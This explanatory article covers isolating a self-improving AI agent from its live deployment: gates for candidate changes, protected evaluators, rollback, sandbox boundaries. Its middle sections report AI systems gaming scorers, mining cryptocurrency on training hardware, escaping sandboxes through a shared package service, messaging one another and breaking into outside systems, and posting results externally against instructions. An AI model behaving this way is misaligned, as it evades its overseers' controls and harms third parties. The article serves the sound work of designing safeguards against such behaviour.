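# Keeping a live AI agent separate from its self-improvement environment, and gating the promotion of new capabilities

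## What a self-improving agent changes, and why changes are tested away from live use

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The model reads a request, picks an action such as a database query or a payment, reads the result and continues until it has an answer. Most agents change only when a person edits them. With a self-improving agent, software also reads the records of earlier runs, looks for failures or useful behavior, and uses what it finds to change the agent's instructions, stored procedures, tools, code or model. People may give feedback or approve the result, but they don't have to write the changes themselves.

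Companies already use such agents with real customers. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that handles after-sales service for a food-delivery platform in seven regions, including Brazil, Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia. It answers complaints about missing or cold meals, looks up orders, pays refunds and passes some cases to human staff. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that improves through a versioned workflow, without retraining the underlying model.

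The example from here on is a food-delivery agent that can pay refunds. Its *live runtime* is the running agent that serves real users and acts on real systems, so the refunds it pays move real money. Its *improvement environment* is the isolated place where developers or their software make, train and test changes to the agent. Many designs keep the two separate and let a change into the live runtime only after it passes predefined checks.

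### The four parts that can change

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *harness* is everything else: prompts, skills, tools, memory and control code. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the software and configuration that govern how a model runs. In the refund agent, the harness gives the model the refund policy, connects it to the order database, stores the conversation so far, and determines when a run ends. A *trace* is the record of one run: the request, the agent's steps, its tool calls and its answer.

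Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide the changeable agent into model, memory, tools and workflow, and write the four together as θ. An update then has the form

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

where τ is a trace, r is the feedback on it, and θ′ is the new set of parts. The next task starts from θ′, yields its own trace and feedback, and so on. The rule goes back to Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, who wrote it for systems that may contain several models. It is very general. The function f may be a training run, a language model with orders to rewrite a file, or a script that adds one line to a list of lessons, and it may alter one part or all four. The feedback r may be a customer's rating, the result of a test or another model's critique. Nothing in the formula requires r to be right, and for a refund agent a five-star rating and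 a correct decision can be very different things.

The four parts differ in how long a change lasts and in how easily a person can see it.

A change to the weights has the widest effect because every later conversation uses them, including conversations that have nothing to do with refunds. The change lasts until someone loads an older copy or trains the model again. It is also the hardest change to see. A reader can compare two versions of a written instruction and find the sentence that differs, but Wei and colleagues note that tracing a difference in behaviour between two sets of weights to its cause can take further controlled experiments.

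Memory holds what the agent has kept from earlier runs, such as a customer's preferences or a summary of a case that went well. An entry can last indefinitely, but it affects the agent only when the harness retrieves it and adds it to the model's context. Anyone can read an entry, but its effect is harder to judge because it depends on what the model infers from many entries together. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a service agent whose memory ties refunds to good ratings starts to offer refunds that nobody asked for, even though every entry may be true.

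An agent can call on tools and skills. A tool performs one operation, such as looking up an order. A *skill* is a stored, reusable procedure, written as instructions or code, that the agent loads when a task calls for it. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a skill four components: a condition for when it applies, the steps, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface through which the agent calls it. A refund skill might apply when a customer reports that an order never arrived, have the agent check the order record and then decide under the refund policy, and end when the payment has gone through or a human has taken over. Skills persist from session to session, whereas the agent makes a plan for one task and then drops it. In their usual forms, skills are also fairly easy to inspect. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) classes skills in code or text as readable and as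 editable without retraining, but finds that most skills trained into add-on weights have neither property.

The workflow is the order of the steps and how the work is divided among them. The refund agent's workflow might send every large refund to a second model for review, and an update might drop that review to save time. Such a change affects every run that passes through the altered point. The workflow code is readable, but reading it may not reveal every effect of a change, because a change to shared context or scheduling can alter the inputs of components that nobody edited.

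The boundaries between the four parts are loose. Gao and colleagues group the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, with memory as context. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) treats it as a separate kind of change, alongside tool definitions, skills and weights. For the refund agent, the classification matters less than knowing what changed, because someone must know that before they can judge the change or undo it.

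### A change that lasts beyond the task

If the agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through, then checks the record, finds no refund and corrects itself, that customer gets a better answer. But the agent itself hasn't changed, and it may well make the same mistake with the next customer. For this reason, Wang and Qi exclude self-correction within a task from their definition of a self-improvement step. They also exclude fixes that a person writes. Gao and colleagues require a lasting effect that changes the agent's policy, meaning how it chooses its next action. A lesson counts if later conversations start from it, whether it came up during one conversation or in a nightly review of thousands.

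An agent that only appends every conversation to a log under fixed rules does not meet this standard, because storage alone is not a change in the agent. The agent has changed if it draws a reusable procedure from the log and loads that procedure next time. Wei and colleagues also distinguish two terms that others use loosely: "self-evolution" is the process of updating, and "self-improvement" is a gain that a comparison has established. The distinction is sensible because a bad change persists just as well as a good one.

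Skill libraries for language-model agents began with Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that played Minecraft by writing programs. One component proposed a task suited to the agent's situation, such as making a stone shovel. GPT-4, the agent's language model, wrote code for the task, and the game ran it. GPT-4 then received error messages and reports from the game, such as "I need two more planks", and tried again. A second instance of GPT-4 acted as critic, using the state of the game to judge whether the task was complete and, if not, suggesting what to do. After four rounds without success, the agent moved on to another task.

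Once the critic approved a program, the agent stored it in a library, indexed by a numerical encoding of its description so that it could be searched by meaning. For each new task, the agent retrieved the five most relevant programs and could combine them into longer ones. GPT-4's weights never changed, so everything the agent learned was in the library. Much later work has grown from this design. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, which runs to May 2026, two are from 2023 and 103 are from 2026. Skills are now also shared as packages of instructions and files, in registries that hold hundreds or thousands of them.

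Voyager learned in the same world in which it acted. This carried little risk, since a bad program only wasted some time in a game. Its critic was another copy of the model that had written the code. Both choices look riskier when the agent can spend a company's money.

### The case for separation

In the bare update rule, whatever f returns serves the next customer. Jiang and colleagues put a decision in between. If θₖ is the version now in use and θ′ₖ the proposed one, then

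θₖ₊₁ = θ′ₖ if Gate(θ′ₖ, θₖ) = 1, and θₖ₊₁ = θₖ otherwise.

The *current version*, θₖ, is the approved agent now in live use. Developers compare any change against it. The *candidate*, θ′ₖ, is a new version of the agent, or of one part of it, that has not yet been approved. The *gate* is the rule for accepting or rejecting the candidate, together with its tests and any human decision. Here θ stands for the weights of the food-delivery model, but the same notation can describe a skill or a workflow. The idea of putting a condition on self-modification is older than language models. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

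Candidate changes are made and tested outside the live runtime mainly because mistakes in live use take effect at once, and some can't be undone. The gate itself could in principle sit inside the live runtime. Wang and Qi's platform undoes a change by restoring the old prompt, tool definition or skill, or by switching back to the earlier weights. This doesn't take back answers that customers have already received or calls that the agent has already made. Paid refunds need separate tracking at the point where the agent calls the payment tool. Testing a refund agent also has side effects, because the tests have to include refunds. If they run against the production systems, they expose customers' data and may pay out real money. Jiang and colleagues therefore test against a simulated business, in which a refund exists only if the simulator has executed it, whatever the agent tells the customer.

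Separation also makes it easier to keep an agent that proposes changes from judging its own work. In the CARE system, a different model from the one being trained finds and diagnoses the failures, because the system's developers think a model that diagnosed itself would reinforce its own errors. Voyager's critic had its own instructions but the same weights as the model that wrote the code, so both could miss the same errors. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness for self-extending agents, points out that an agent with access to its evaluator can raise its score by changing the test, and concludes that someone other than the optimizer should control the criteria.

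The *protected layer* consists of the evaluator, test data, permissions and release records, which the agent being improved cannot change. A refund agent that could edit its own spending limit, or delete the test cases it fails, would have no meaningful gate. Even with a protected layer, an agent can still engage in *reward hacking*, which means raising its measured score in ways that don't serve the measure's purpose. For example, a refund agent might make no refund errors because it hands every difficult customer to human staff, without changing any test files.

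An agent also needs an earlier version to return to if a change goes wrong. If the old prompt or weights still exist, undoing the change means copying a file. If the update overwrote them, someone has to construct an undo, which is itself a new candidate. Wang and Qi observe that it must then pass the same check that just approved the mistake. Working on a copy avoids this problem as long as the platform also keeps the old version after release. The unchanged current version also provides a standard of comparison. When it and the candidate face the same cases under the same conditions, a difference in results is evidence about the agents. In live use, the customers, policies and weather change from week to week, so they could also explain the difference.

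### What separation costs

Testing changes away from live use delays them. Each food-delivery version served for one to two weeks, so a fault found on the first day could stay in the weights until the next version at the earliest. Managers also revise refund policies without waiting for a training cycle, and until the next update the live model has to follow the new policy from its instructions alone. Some designs avoid the delay by letting the agent learn during live work, with no offline stage, but they lose the protection of offline testing.

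Evaluation takes a lot of computation because a candidate has to run through whole tasks, each with many calls to a model. A single pass may also mislead because models vary from run to run. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Zhao (2026) criticizes existing methods for showing whether a modification helped only after computationally intensive evaluations, and proposes a component that forecasts the outcome beforehand. The forecast guides an optional revision before the modification is evaluated.

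The deeper objection is that a test differs from the live job. A simulated customer may be more patient than a real one, or may never make the awkward requests that a real one does. Jiang and colleagues list four conditions that their simulation depends on: the cases must cover the decisions that matter, the marking must agree with the policy in force, the simulated customer may know only what a customer would have seen, and the state of the business may change only through executed actions and the passage of time. Even then, they do not treat a simulation score as a prediction of customer satisfaction, and they follow the simulation with a trial on part of the live traffic.

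So the separation in this system is incomplete, and probably has to be. Offline tests keep the worst candidates away from customers, and a limited live trial catches some of the faults the tests miss, but it exposes some customers to them. The amount of delay and expense worth accepting for these checks depends on what the agent can do. The case for them is weak for a game-playing agent, strong for one that pays out money, and stronger still for one used in a clinic, where, as Wei and colleagues note, restoring the software cannot recover a missed treatment window.

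### The path of one change

Suppose the refund agent's traces show that it repeatedly tells customers their order is on its way without checking. A person or program reviews the traces in the improvement environment to decide which part of the agent is at fault. If the skill never mentions the order record, retraining the model would be the wrong fix. The candidate is then a copy of the skill with one added instruction to query the order before saying anything about it.

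The gate then runs the current version and the candidate on *held-out tasks*, which were not used to make or choose the candidate. Testing on the conversations that prompted the change would show mainly that the new instruction fits those conversations. The candidate may handle the late orders correctly but fail elsewhere, perhaps by querying the record and then refusing a refund that the policy allows. A *regression* is a case that the current version handles correctly and the candidate does not. The gate's rule determines whether a few regressions should block a candidate that is better on average. The CARE gate accepts a small loss on one of its two offline scores if a larger gain on the other outweighs it, and then requires the live trial and a person's approval.

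*Promotion* makes an accepted candidate the current version. Real customers then depend on it, and the operator monitors ratings, complaints, the sums paid out and the share of conversations that go to human staff. If the new skill does harm, *rollback* returns the live agent to an earlier approved version, but people still have to sort out the refunds it wrongly paid or refused. If the skill does well, its traces are used to develop the next candidate.

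## How the live agent and the improvement environment are kept apart

Two things regularly cross the boundary between a live agent and its improvement environment. Traces leave the live runtime, because developers can't repair failures they haven't seen, and accepted candidates come back. Each candidate should be the same fixed, versioned object that the gate tested, such as a skill file or a set of weights with its own identifier. If someone can edit a refund skill after the test, the results may not apply to the version customers get.

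Live credentials, such as the payment key, should stay out of the improvement environment. So should write access to production, because it would let a candidate reach customers without passing the gate. The evaluator often runs in the improvement environment, since the tests take place there, but it belongs to the protected layer.

Traces are meant to pass from the live runtime to the improvement environment, but they need careful handling. A refund trace may contain a name, an address and a photograph of a meal, and once it leaves the live runtime, the customer's privacy depends on how well the improvement environment is sealed. The operator can remove such details first, but this risks removing the detail that explains the failure.

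Something also has to enforce the boundary. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system in which the user creates an agent by listing the network addresses it may reach, the files it may read or write, and the credentials it needs. A protected virtual machine then handles every file access and network connection, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The system also logs each access and anchors the log in an append-only ledger off the device, so the evidence survives even if an attacker later takes over the virtual machine. An operator of the refund agent could use these settings to give the live agent the order database and the payment key, and to give its copy in the improvement environment the address of a simulated business and no key.

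### MOSS: rewriting a live agent's source code

In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a full cycle of this kind around OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through WhatsApp, Slack and other channels. Their system, also called MOSS, rewrites the assistant's source code, while most comparable systems for deployed agents change only prompts, skills, memory or workflows. Cai and colleagues argue that those changes can't fix a fault in the program around the model. If that program sends a customer's photograph to the wrong conversation, rewording the refund policy won't help. A code change also takes effect whether or not the model follows a new instruction.

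The live assistant runs in a container, a packaged program that an operator can start, stop or replace as a unit. The user's conversations, memory and credentials are stored on a separate volume attached to the container. A supervising program runs on the host machine, outside the container, because a program can't start its own replacement after it has shut down.

A cycle begins with failures from live use. A scheduled job scans new conversations, splits them into segments and scores them, and the weak segments go into a batch. A user who is unhappy with an answer can also have the agent flag it. By default the batch closes at eight segments. Before any code changes, an evaluation stage scores the original transcripts on four to seven criteria per task, each rated strong, adequate, weak or missing. MOSS then locks the list of criteria, so the standard stays the same in later rounds.

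Each round has seven stages. MOSS controls their order and leaves the work within them to an outside coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex:

1. Locate: read the failed runs and write a diagnosis, without proposing a fix.
2. Plan: name the root cause and the files to change.
3. Plan-Review: approve the plan, or reject it as misdirected or too narrow.
4. Implement: write the code.
5. Code-Review: compare the code with the plan.
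6. Task-Evaluate: score the candidate's trial runs on the locked points.
7. Verdict: declare the batch fixed, ask for another round, or stop because the model has reached its limit or no change to the harness can help.

The trial runs take place between the fifth and sixth stages. The supervisor starts several short-lived containers from the candidate's build, the same build that would later go live, and has the agent attempt each task in the batch several times. These containers have isolated networking and no access to the user's volume, so a faulty candidate can't read the stored credentials or damage the user's memory during a trial.

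If the batch is judged fixed, the live agent tells the user that a new version is ready. The supervisor restarts the container with the new build and the old volume only after the user authorizes it. It then checks the new version every five seconds for 90 seconds. If the new version passes three checks in a row, the promotion is complete. Otherwise, the supervisor restores the previous version, which it looks up in a separate record of the last good build. These checks test only whether the program is running and responding, so a refund agent that refuses every valid claim could still pass.

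The separation is strict for the trials and looser elsewhere. The coding agent runs on the host machine with network access, which Cai and colleagues say the editing requires. The user's approval normally passes through the live agent, which then runs the release command, so an agent that misread a remark as consent could start its own replacement. MOSS labels a candidate "converged" when it is ready for release, either because the failures are fixed or because several rounds have brought no further gain and the program has kept the best result so far. Users should know which applies before they approve the candidate.

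### What the case study measured

Cai and colleagues tested MOSS on four tasks from Claw-Eval, a benchmark for agents, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the assistant's model. The four were Chinese and English versions of two tasks. In one, the agent had to list urgent support tickets and check whether staff had met the promised deadlines. In the other, it had to trace failed restocking jobs through several connected services. The original assistant mostly gave incomplete answers and averaged 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.75.

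MOSS traced the half-answers to the harness. The agent tended to bundle several lookups into one command, and the harness merged the results, some of which were no longer matched to the right item. The fix changed three files and added 177 lines. It gave the model a hint when a result covered several items and blocked the bundled form of the command so that the agent would make separate calls. After one round, the average rose to 0.61.

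| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket deadlines, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Ticket deadlines, English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Restocking jobs, Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Restocking jobs, English | 0.21 | 0.90 |

Only the English restocking task averaged above the pass mark. Its Chinese counterpart gained about a third as much. The difference may reflect the language or just noise, since each score is the mean of three runs.

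The same four tasks served as input and as test, so the result is good evidence that the loop can diagnose and reduce a failure it has been shown in the code of a large working system, but it is not evidence about other tasks. The new rule blocks a form of command for every user, including any whose tasks depended on it, and testing on held-out tasks could have revealed such cases. For this run the pipeline also acknowledged its own request for consent, so the study can't show whether a human reviewer would have caught a bad change. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 355 papers in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* and found that controlled evaluations like this one are common, but evidence from sustained operation is more limited.

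Live batches have another weakness that the benchmark scores avoid. MOSS uses the original transcripts as the baseline instead of rerunning the current version, and many of those transcripts are in the batch because they went badly. Models vary from run to run, so even an unchanged agent would probably do better on a second attempt at its worst conversations. Some of the gain MOSS measures in ordinary use may come from the second attempt alone. Rerunning the current version alongside the new one would separate that effect from the gain due to the new version.

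### Why the protected layer lies outside the agent's reach

Changes to an agent's source code might remove the code that restrains it. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes system-provided infrastructure, such as permission limits, validators and sandboxes, from code the agent writes for itself, such as temporary tools, skills and regression tests. The protected layer has to consist of infrastructure. An agent's own tests can be useful, and the coding agent in the MOSS study wrote some, but a gate that relied on them alone would let the agent decide what it is tested on.

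A program that searches for ways to reduce failures can undermine safeguards without any ill will. If many refunds fail because they exceed the agent's spending limit, the program will find that raising the limit greatly reduces failures. It may just as easily find a weakness in the evaluator.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes HASE, a system that trains a fairly small model that can either submit a solution or edit selected parts of its harness. In one task, the model had to place circles inside a square without overlaps. The scorer used in training didn't check whether the circles overlapped or stayed inside the square. The model exploited this gap and scored 35.46, while the best valid score in the whole experiment was about 2.64. A second evaluator, which the model couldn't edit, gave the same solution a score of 0.

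At that point the model had found a flaw in the scorer but hadn't altered it, and the disagreement with the fixed evaluator exposed the flaw. HASE then let the model repair the scorer, but accepted a repair only if it resolved more of the recorded disagreements and didn't break cases the scorer already handled correctly. The first repair added the missing checks for edges and overlaps. Later the model exploited an overlap tolerance that was still too loose, the fixed evaluator again returned 0, and a second repair tightened the tolerance. After that the two evaluators agreed.

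So part of an evaluator can be editable if a fixed evaluator checks it, but a reliable fixed evaluator can be hard to find. HASE assumes an outside evaluator that is always right. Geometry can supply one, because anyone can compute whether two circles overlap. The refund agent's nearest equivalent is a group of people applying the refund policy, who are slow and expensive and sometimes disagree. Even in geometry, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, agreement between the two evaluators covers only the cases seen so far.

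HASE also lists the components that can be edited for each task. These are the prompt and the scorer for the circles and another geometry problem, and the context and the memory for sorting texts into categories. For finding formulas that predict stock returns, the list includes the context and the prompt but not the scorer, because Luo and colleagues consider financial backtests too complex or risky to repair automatically. An edit first applies only to the run that made it. At the end of each training phase, a fixed program reviews the candidates and makes the best stable one permanent.

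Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, takes nearly the opposite approach by letting the agent change any part of its harness, which starts at 49 lines. The safeguards are outside the harness. A fixed execution interface calls the model, runs its commands and records everything. After each update, an outside program checks that the edits touch only the harness, that the number of new lines is within a limit, and that the new version can complete a task with a stand-in for the model. The agent works in isolated sandboxes, and while it edits the harness it can reach only a few sites, such as those that distribute software packages. In evaluations, the reference answers and grading tests are added to the environment only after the agent has finished.

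If a designer forgets to include a part in the list of editable parts, that part stays locked and the agent perhaps improves less than it could. When the whole harness is editable, a safety rule written into it can be deleted. Xu names this risk and recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness and reviewing the evolved code before use. For an agent that pays out money, a list of editable parts seems the better default.

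An isolated agent still needs a gate for new versions. Xu's framework accepts any new version that passes the engineering checks, without comparing its scores with the old one's. One of the four models, GPT-5.6 Luna, added a mechanism that deleted old parts of a long conversation. Runs became longer because the deleted parts contained information the agent needed, including users' requests. The model misclassified the longer runs as pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Although every edit was within bounds, the final version scored 9.23 percentage points below the 49-line harness the model had started from.

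### Containing the improvement environment

The separation has to keep untested changes away from customers and also contain the agent during training and testing. In those stages the agent runs code, often in thousands of parallel copies and with fewer safeguards than a released product, and it can try to use anything its environment connects to. Several companies have reported agents that acted outside the environments meant to contain them.

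*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of ROME, an Alibaba agent. The company's cloud firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration fault or an outside attacker. When the violations kept recurring, they compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the violations coincided with the agent's tool calls. The agent had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine and diverted training hardware to mining. Neither was part of any assigned task. The logs are strong evidence that the agent did it, though they can't establish why training led to this behavior. The training environment lacked effective control over outgoing traffic and computing resources. The training curves had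 shown no warning signs, and the alarm came from a security system unrelated to the training.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a larger case, in which models in training and evaluation got past their network isolation between May and July 2026 and, in July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The sandboxes had no internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service for installing software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The agents used it first to leave messages for one another and then to get out. Once one agent had found a route, others could read about it. Xu's exception for package sites is a similar, sensible convenience, and it should count as part of the boundary.

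Several other safeguards were missing. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate after investigators knew what to look for. A team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the warning didn't reach the people who handled the first security incident in July. The tests also ran without the released product's harness and system prompt. OpenAI later found that adding these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the same kind of test, yet self-improving systems are often free to rewrite both.

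Impossible tasks made the problem worse. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, no model had ever solved 198, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises the company's testing partners to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they run it, because agents often look for other ways to finish a task that they can't complete. A simulated refund system that is down for the day creates the same situation on a small scale.

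In Anthropic's own incidents, someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside partner's test environment, and Claude models running there gained access to real computer systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the environment's configuration. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a monitor that can block actions. It now asks partners to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, to keep the keys for the model's interface outside the sandbox, and to check that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation. It also advises them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

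An instruction is still a weak boundary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company tested and then used internally on a limited basis. That use revealed failures the tests had missed, and the company paused access. IT Brief UK reported that in one case the model was told to share a benchmark result only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the benchmark's public instructions and submitted the result to an outside code repository. It couldn't have done so without write access to outside repositories.

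Repairs to a boundary can fail too. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes in August, but on September 20 an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during a search task. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Kahn also reports that in some of the earlier incidents OpenAI's agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images to the internet, which is probably the most relevant detail for anyone who copies live traces into a test environment.

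OpenAI resumed the training in October and barred internet access for its most advanced models in training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline environment with several layers of isolation. The company had its strongest models attack this environment, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is better for a company to find these weaknesses in its own tests, but they also suggest that no single layer is safe to rely on.

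Most of these cases involved very capable models, and several came from tests of hacking ability with safeguards deliberately reduced. A refund agent practising on a simulated business poses a much smaller risk. But ROME was being trained for general software work, and the gaps were mundane ones, such as a shared service, an open connection and an unmonitored test. A small company could easily leave the same gaps open, or forget to remove a live payment key from a configuration file.

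| Boundary | What it prevents | What follows if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details stay out of exported traces | Customers' data entering tests and training | Any escape or careless log can expose real people |
| Live credentials stay in the live runtime | Tests that act on real accounts | A failed test pays out real money |
| The improvement environment has no write access to production | Candidates reaching users without approval | Customers get an untested agent, and the gate has no effect |
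| Candidates are fixed and versioned | Edits between test and release | Test results apply to a different version from the one in use |
| Evaluator and test data lie outside the editable parts | Higher scores through a weaker or familiar test | The score rises while the work stays the same or gets worse |
| Permissions and spending limits lie outside the harness | An agent widening its own powers | One harness edit can remove a safeguard for every user |
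| The network is closed by default, including shared services | Actions on outside systems during training or tests | The agent can harm third parties, and the operator has to answer for it |
| Parallel runs can't communicate | Agents sharing answers, credentials and ways out | One agent's discovery becomes available to all |
| Monitoring is connected to a tested shutdown | A known breach continuing | Staff see the problem while the agent keeps running |

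## How live records become a proposed change

Skill Optimization, a feature of Microsoft's Foundry platform, drafts new or updated skills from the traces of live work. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains the feature using the case of a retail customer who asked to cancel a $33 order four hours after placing it. The shop's support agent said the cancellation was free and promised a full refund. The policy in the agent's system prompt set a $5 fee after two hours, so the correct refund was $28. The software logged no error and the response time was normal, so the trace was the only record of the mistake.

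Ordinary monitoring misses this kind of error. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a retail assistant recommends an order change before checking whether the order is eligible, yet every tool call succeeds. To correct such a fault, someone has to search the traces for failed runs, work out what they have in common, and write an instruction that doesn't affect the successful runs. According to Komma and colleagues, most teams do this only after an incident. An earlier Microsoft tool could improve an agent's instructions, but it needed a dataset and an evaluator, which are often the hardest things to build.

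### From a wrong refund to a draft skill

Each run of Skill Optimization starts from a limited sample of recent traces, any feedback on them, and the skills the agent already uses. The system looks for recurring mistakes, answers that barely passed, and habits worth keeping. A single failure may reflect one odd request. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) makes the general point that comparing many traces separates reusable patterns from the noise of particular tasks. The refund error appeared in other traces from the same week. A rare but serious mistake could easily be absent from the sample, or appear only once and not look like a pattern.

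The system labels each trace as acceptable or in need of improvement, and an analyst model writes a lesson that must quote the trace. The system drops any quotation that isn't in the trace, then any lesson with no quotations left, because Komma and colleagues think a wrong lesson does more harm than a missing one. This rule catches invented evidence but not bad reasoning. An analyst model could quote the promise of $33 word for word and still write a lesson saying that the agent should mention free cancellation sooner. Finding that error requires comparing the promise with the policy.

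Comparing a good and a bad answer to the same request would show most clearly what went wrong, but live users rarely ask the same question twice. The system therefore compares each trace with others from the same batch that had the opposite outcome, and it asks the analyst model to focus on how each answer was put together rather than on its topic. This works best when the content is right but the form is wrong, as with a missing field or an amount written as text. It probably helps less with the cancelled order, where the amount itself was wrong.

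A planner model then reads all the lessons together with the existing skills. It decides which skills to update and which to create, aiming for the smallest change that fixes the pattern. The cancelled order leads to a "Cancel requests" section in a skill, and the system prompt stays unchanged. The agent already had the $5 rule but failed to apply it, so the new section can serve as a reminder at the right moment. If the section repeats the amount, managers who raise the fee will have to change it in two places.

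If the team has set up evaluation, the system scores the candidate against the current agent on traces it didn't learn from. Every candidate also goes through quality checks and a static security scan, which examines the file without running it. The system saves each accepted candidate as a version that nobody can edit, and it reports the reason for each change and the traces behind each lesson. Only the developer can attach a skill to a live agent, and the developer can also go back to the previous version.

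Komma and colleagues tested the learned skills on Microsoft's internal benchmarks, using questions the agents hadn't seen. Scores rose by 9.2 points on average and by 19.9 at most. For teams without an evaluator, Skill Optimization generates a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring answers. The rubric pointed in the right direction in 31 of 35 runs. Microsoft modeled the benchmarks on common business tasks, and they don't measure how much a particular shop's agent would gain from its own traffic. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), Foundry's optimizer was still in preview in November.

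### SkillOpt: limiting each edit

In Skill Optimization, the smallest sufficient change is a goal for the planner. SkillOpt sets a numerical limit. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, treat the skill file as something to train, much as developers train weights, while the model that uses it stays fixed. Running the agent on a task x with a skill s yields a trace and a score r(x, s) between 0 and 1. The aim is to find

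s* = arg max over s ∈ C of (1/|D|) Σ r(x, s), summed over the tasks x in D

where C is the set of candidate skills made from a set of training tasks, and D is a separate set of selection tasks. A third set of tasks supplies only the final test score.

By default, the agent first attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill. A second model, the optimizer, reads the traces in groups of eight, separating failures from successes. It uses the failures to find new or corrected rules and the successes to identify what to preserve. The optimizer then proposes additions, deletions and replacements, merges duplicates and ranks the remaining edits. It may apply at most four edits per step at first, and later at most two. The agent then attempts the selection tasks with the edited skill, which replaces the current one only if it scores strictly higher.

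The optimizer also receives the edits rejected earlier in the same pass through the training tasks, along with how much each one lowered the score, so it can avoid proposing them again. At the end of a pass, it compares the previous skill and the new one on the same 20 tasks. It then writes longer-term guidance, which has to pass the same gate, into a part of the file that ordinary edits can't change.

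With GPT-5.5 as the agent's model, SkillOpt raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.8 without a skill to 82.3. Choosing the best competing method for each benchmark would have given an average of 76.9. SkillOpt came first or tied for first on all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness that Yang and colleagues tested. The finished skills contained one to four accepted edits, and a single edit produced the 39-point gain on questions about office documents. Training one skill used between 21 million and 214 million tokens. On spreadsheet tasks, the score was 47.5 after training on one example and 78.0 after training on the full set.

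The evidence for the edit limit is weaker. Removing it lowered scores on three benchmarks by 1.8 to 4.0 points, with the largest drop in mathematics. But with the same limit of four edits, the mathematics score was 61.3 in one comparison and 56.5 in another, so a difference of that size could be chance. Removing both the end-of-pass guidance and the optimizer's own notes on which edits had worked lowered the spreadsheet score by 22.5 points, which is much harder to explain by chance. These comparisons all kept the gate in place, so they don't measure how much the gate contributes.

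SkillOpt depends on a good scorer. Microsoft's *SkillOpt*, a shorter account for general readers, recommends the method "wherever automatic evaluation or a reliable verifier exists". Because the spreadsheet grader reads the values in cells, one learned skill has the agent write in computed values even when the request mentions formulas, which would leave users who wanted a self-updating formula worse off. The gate checks only the score, and *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a setup in which it can adopt harmful edits because they score well. For a refund agent, a program can check the $28, but it's much harder to check whether the agent explained the fee well.

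An optimizer that reads the grader's comments may also copy answers into the skill. To prevent this, *SkillNEO* (2026) describes one filter that removes answer text from the comments before the optimizer sees them, and another that searches the edited files for exact five-word sequences from the private answers. If the second filter finds a match, the editing model receives only a general rejection message, so that the message doesn't reveal the answer.

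Some operators can't run an agent through new tasks, perhaps because they have no simulated business. *TeleTune* (2026) describes a similar loop that uses only recorded data. Each new rule must address an observed failure, and the system keeps a set of edits only if those edits raise the score on separate recorded data.

### What happens when a model rewrites skills without evidence

Some systems skip the scoring. By default, Nous Research's Hermes Agent edits skills without testing the changes. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme version of this in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. They gave each of six models an expert-written skill and a one-sentence topic, and told it to identify problems and improve the skill. The models saw no tasks, traces or scores. Each model rewrote the skill for thirty rounds, starting each round from its previous version,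 and then worked with the result.

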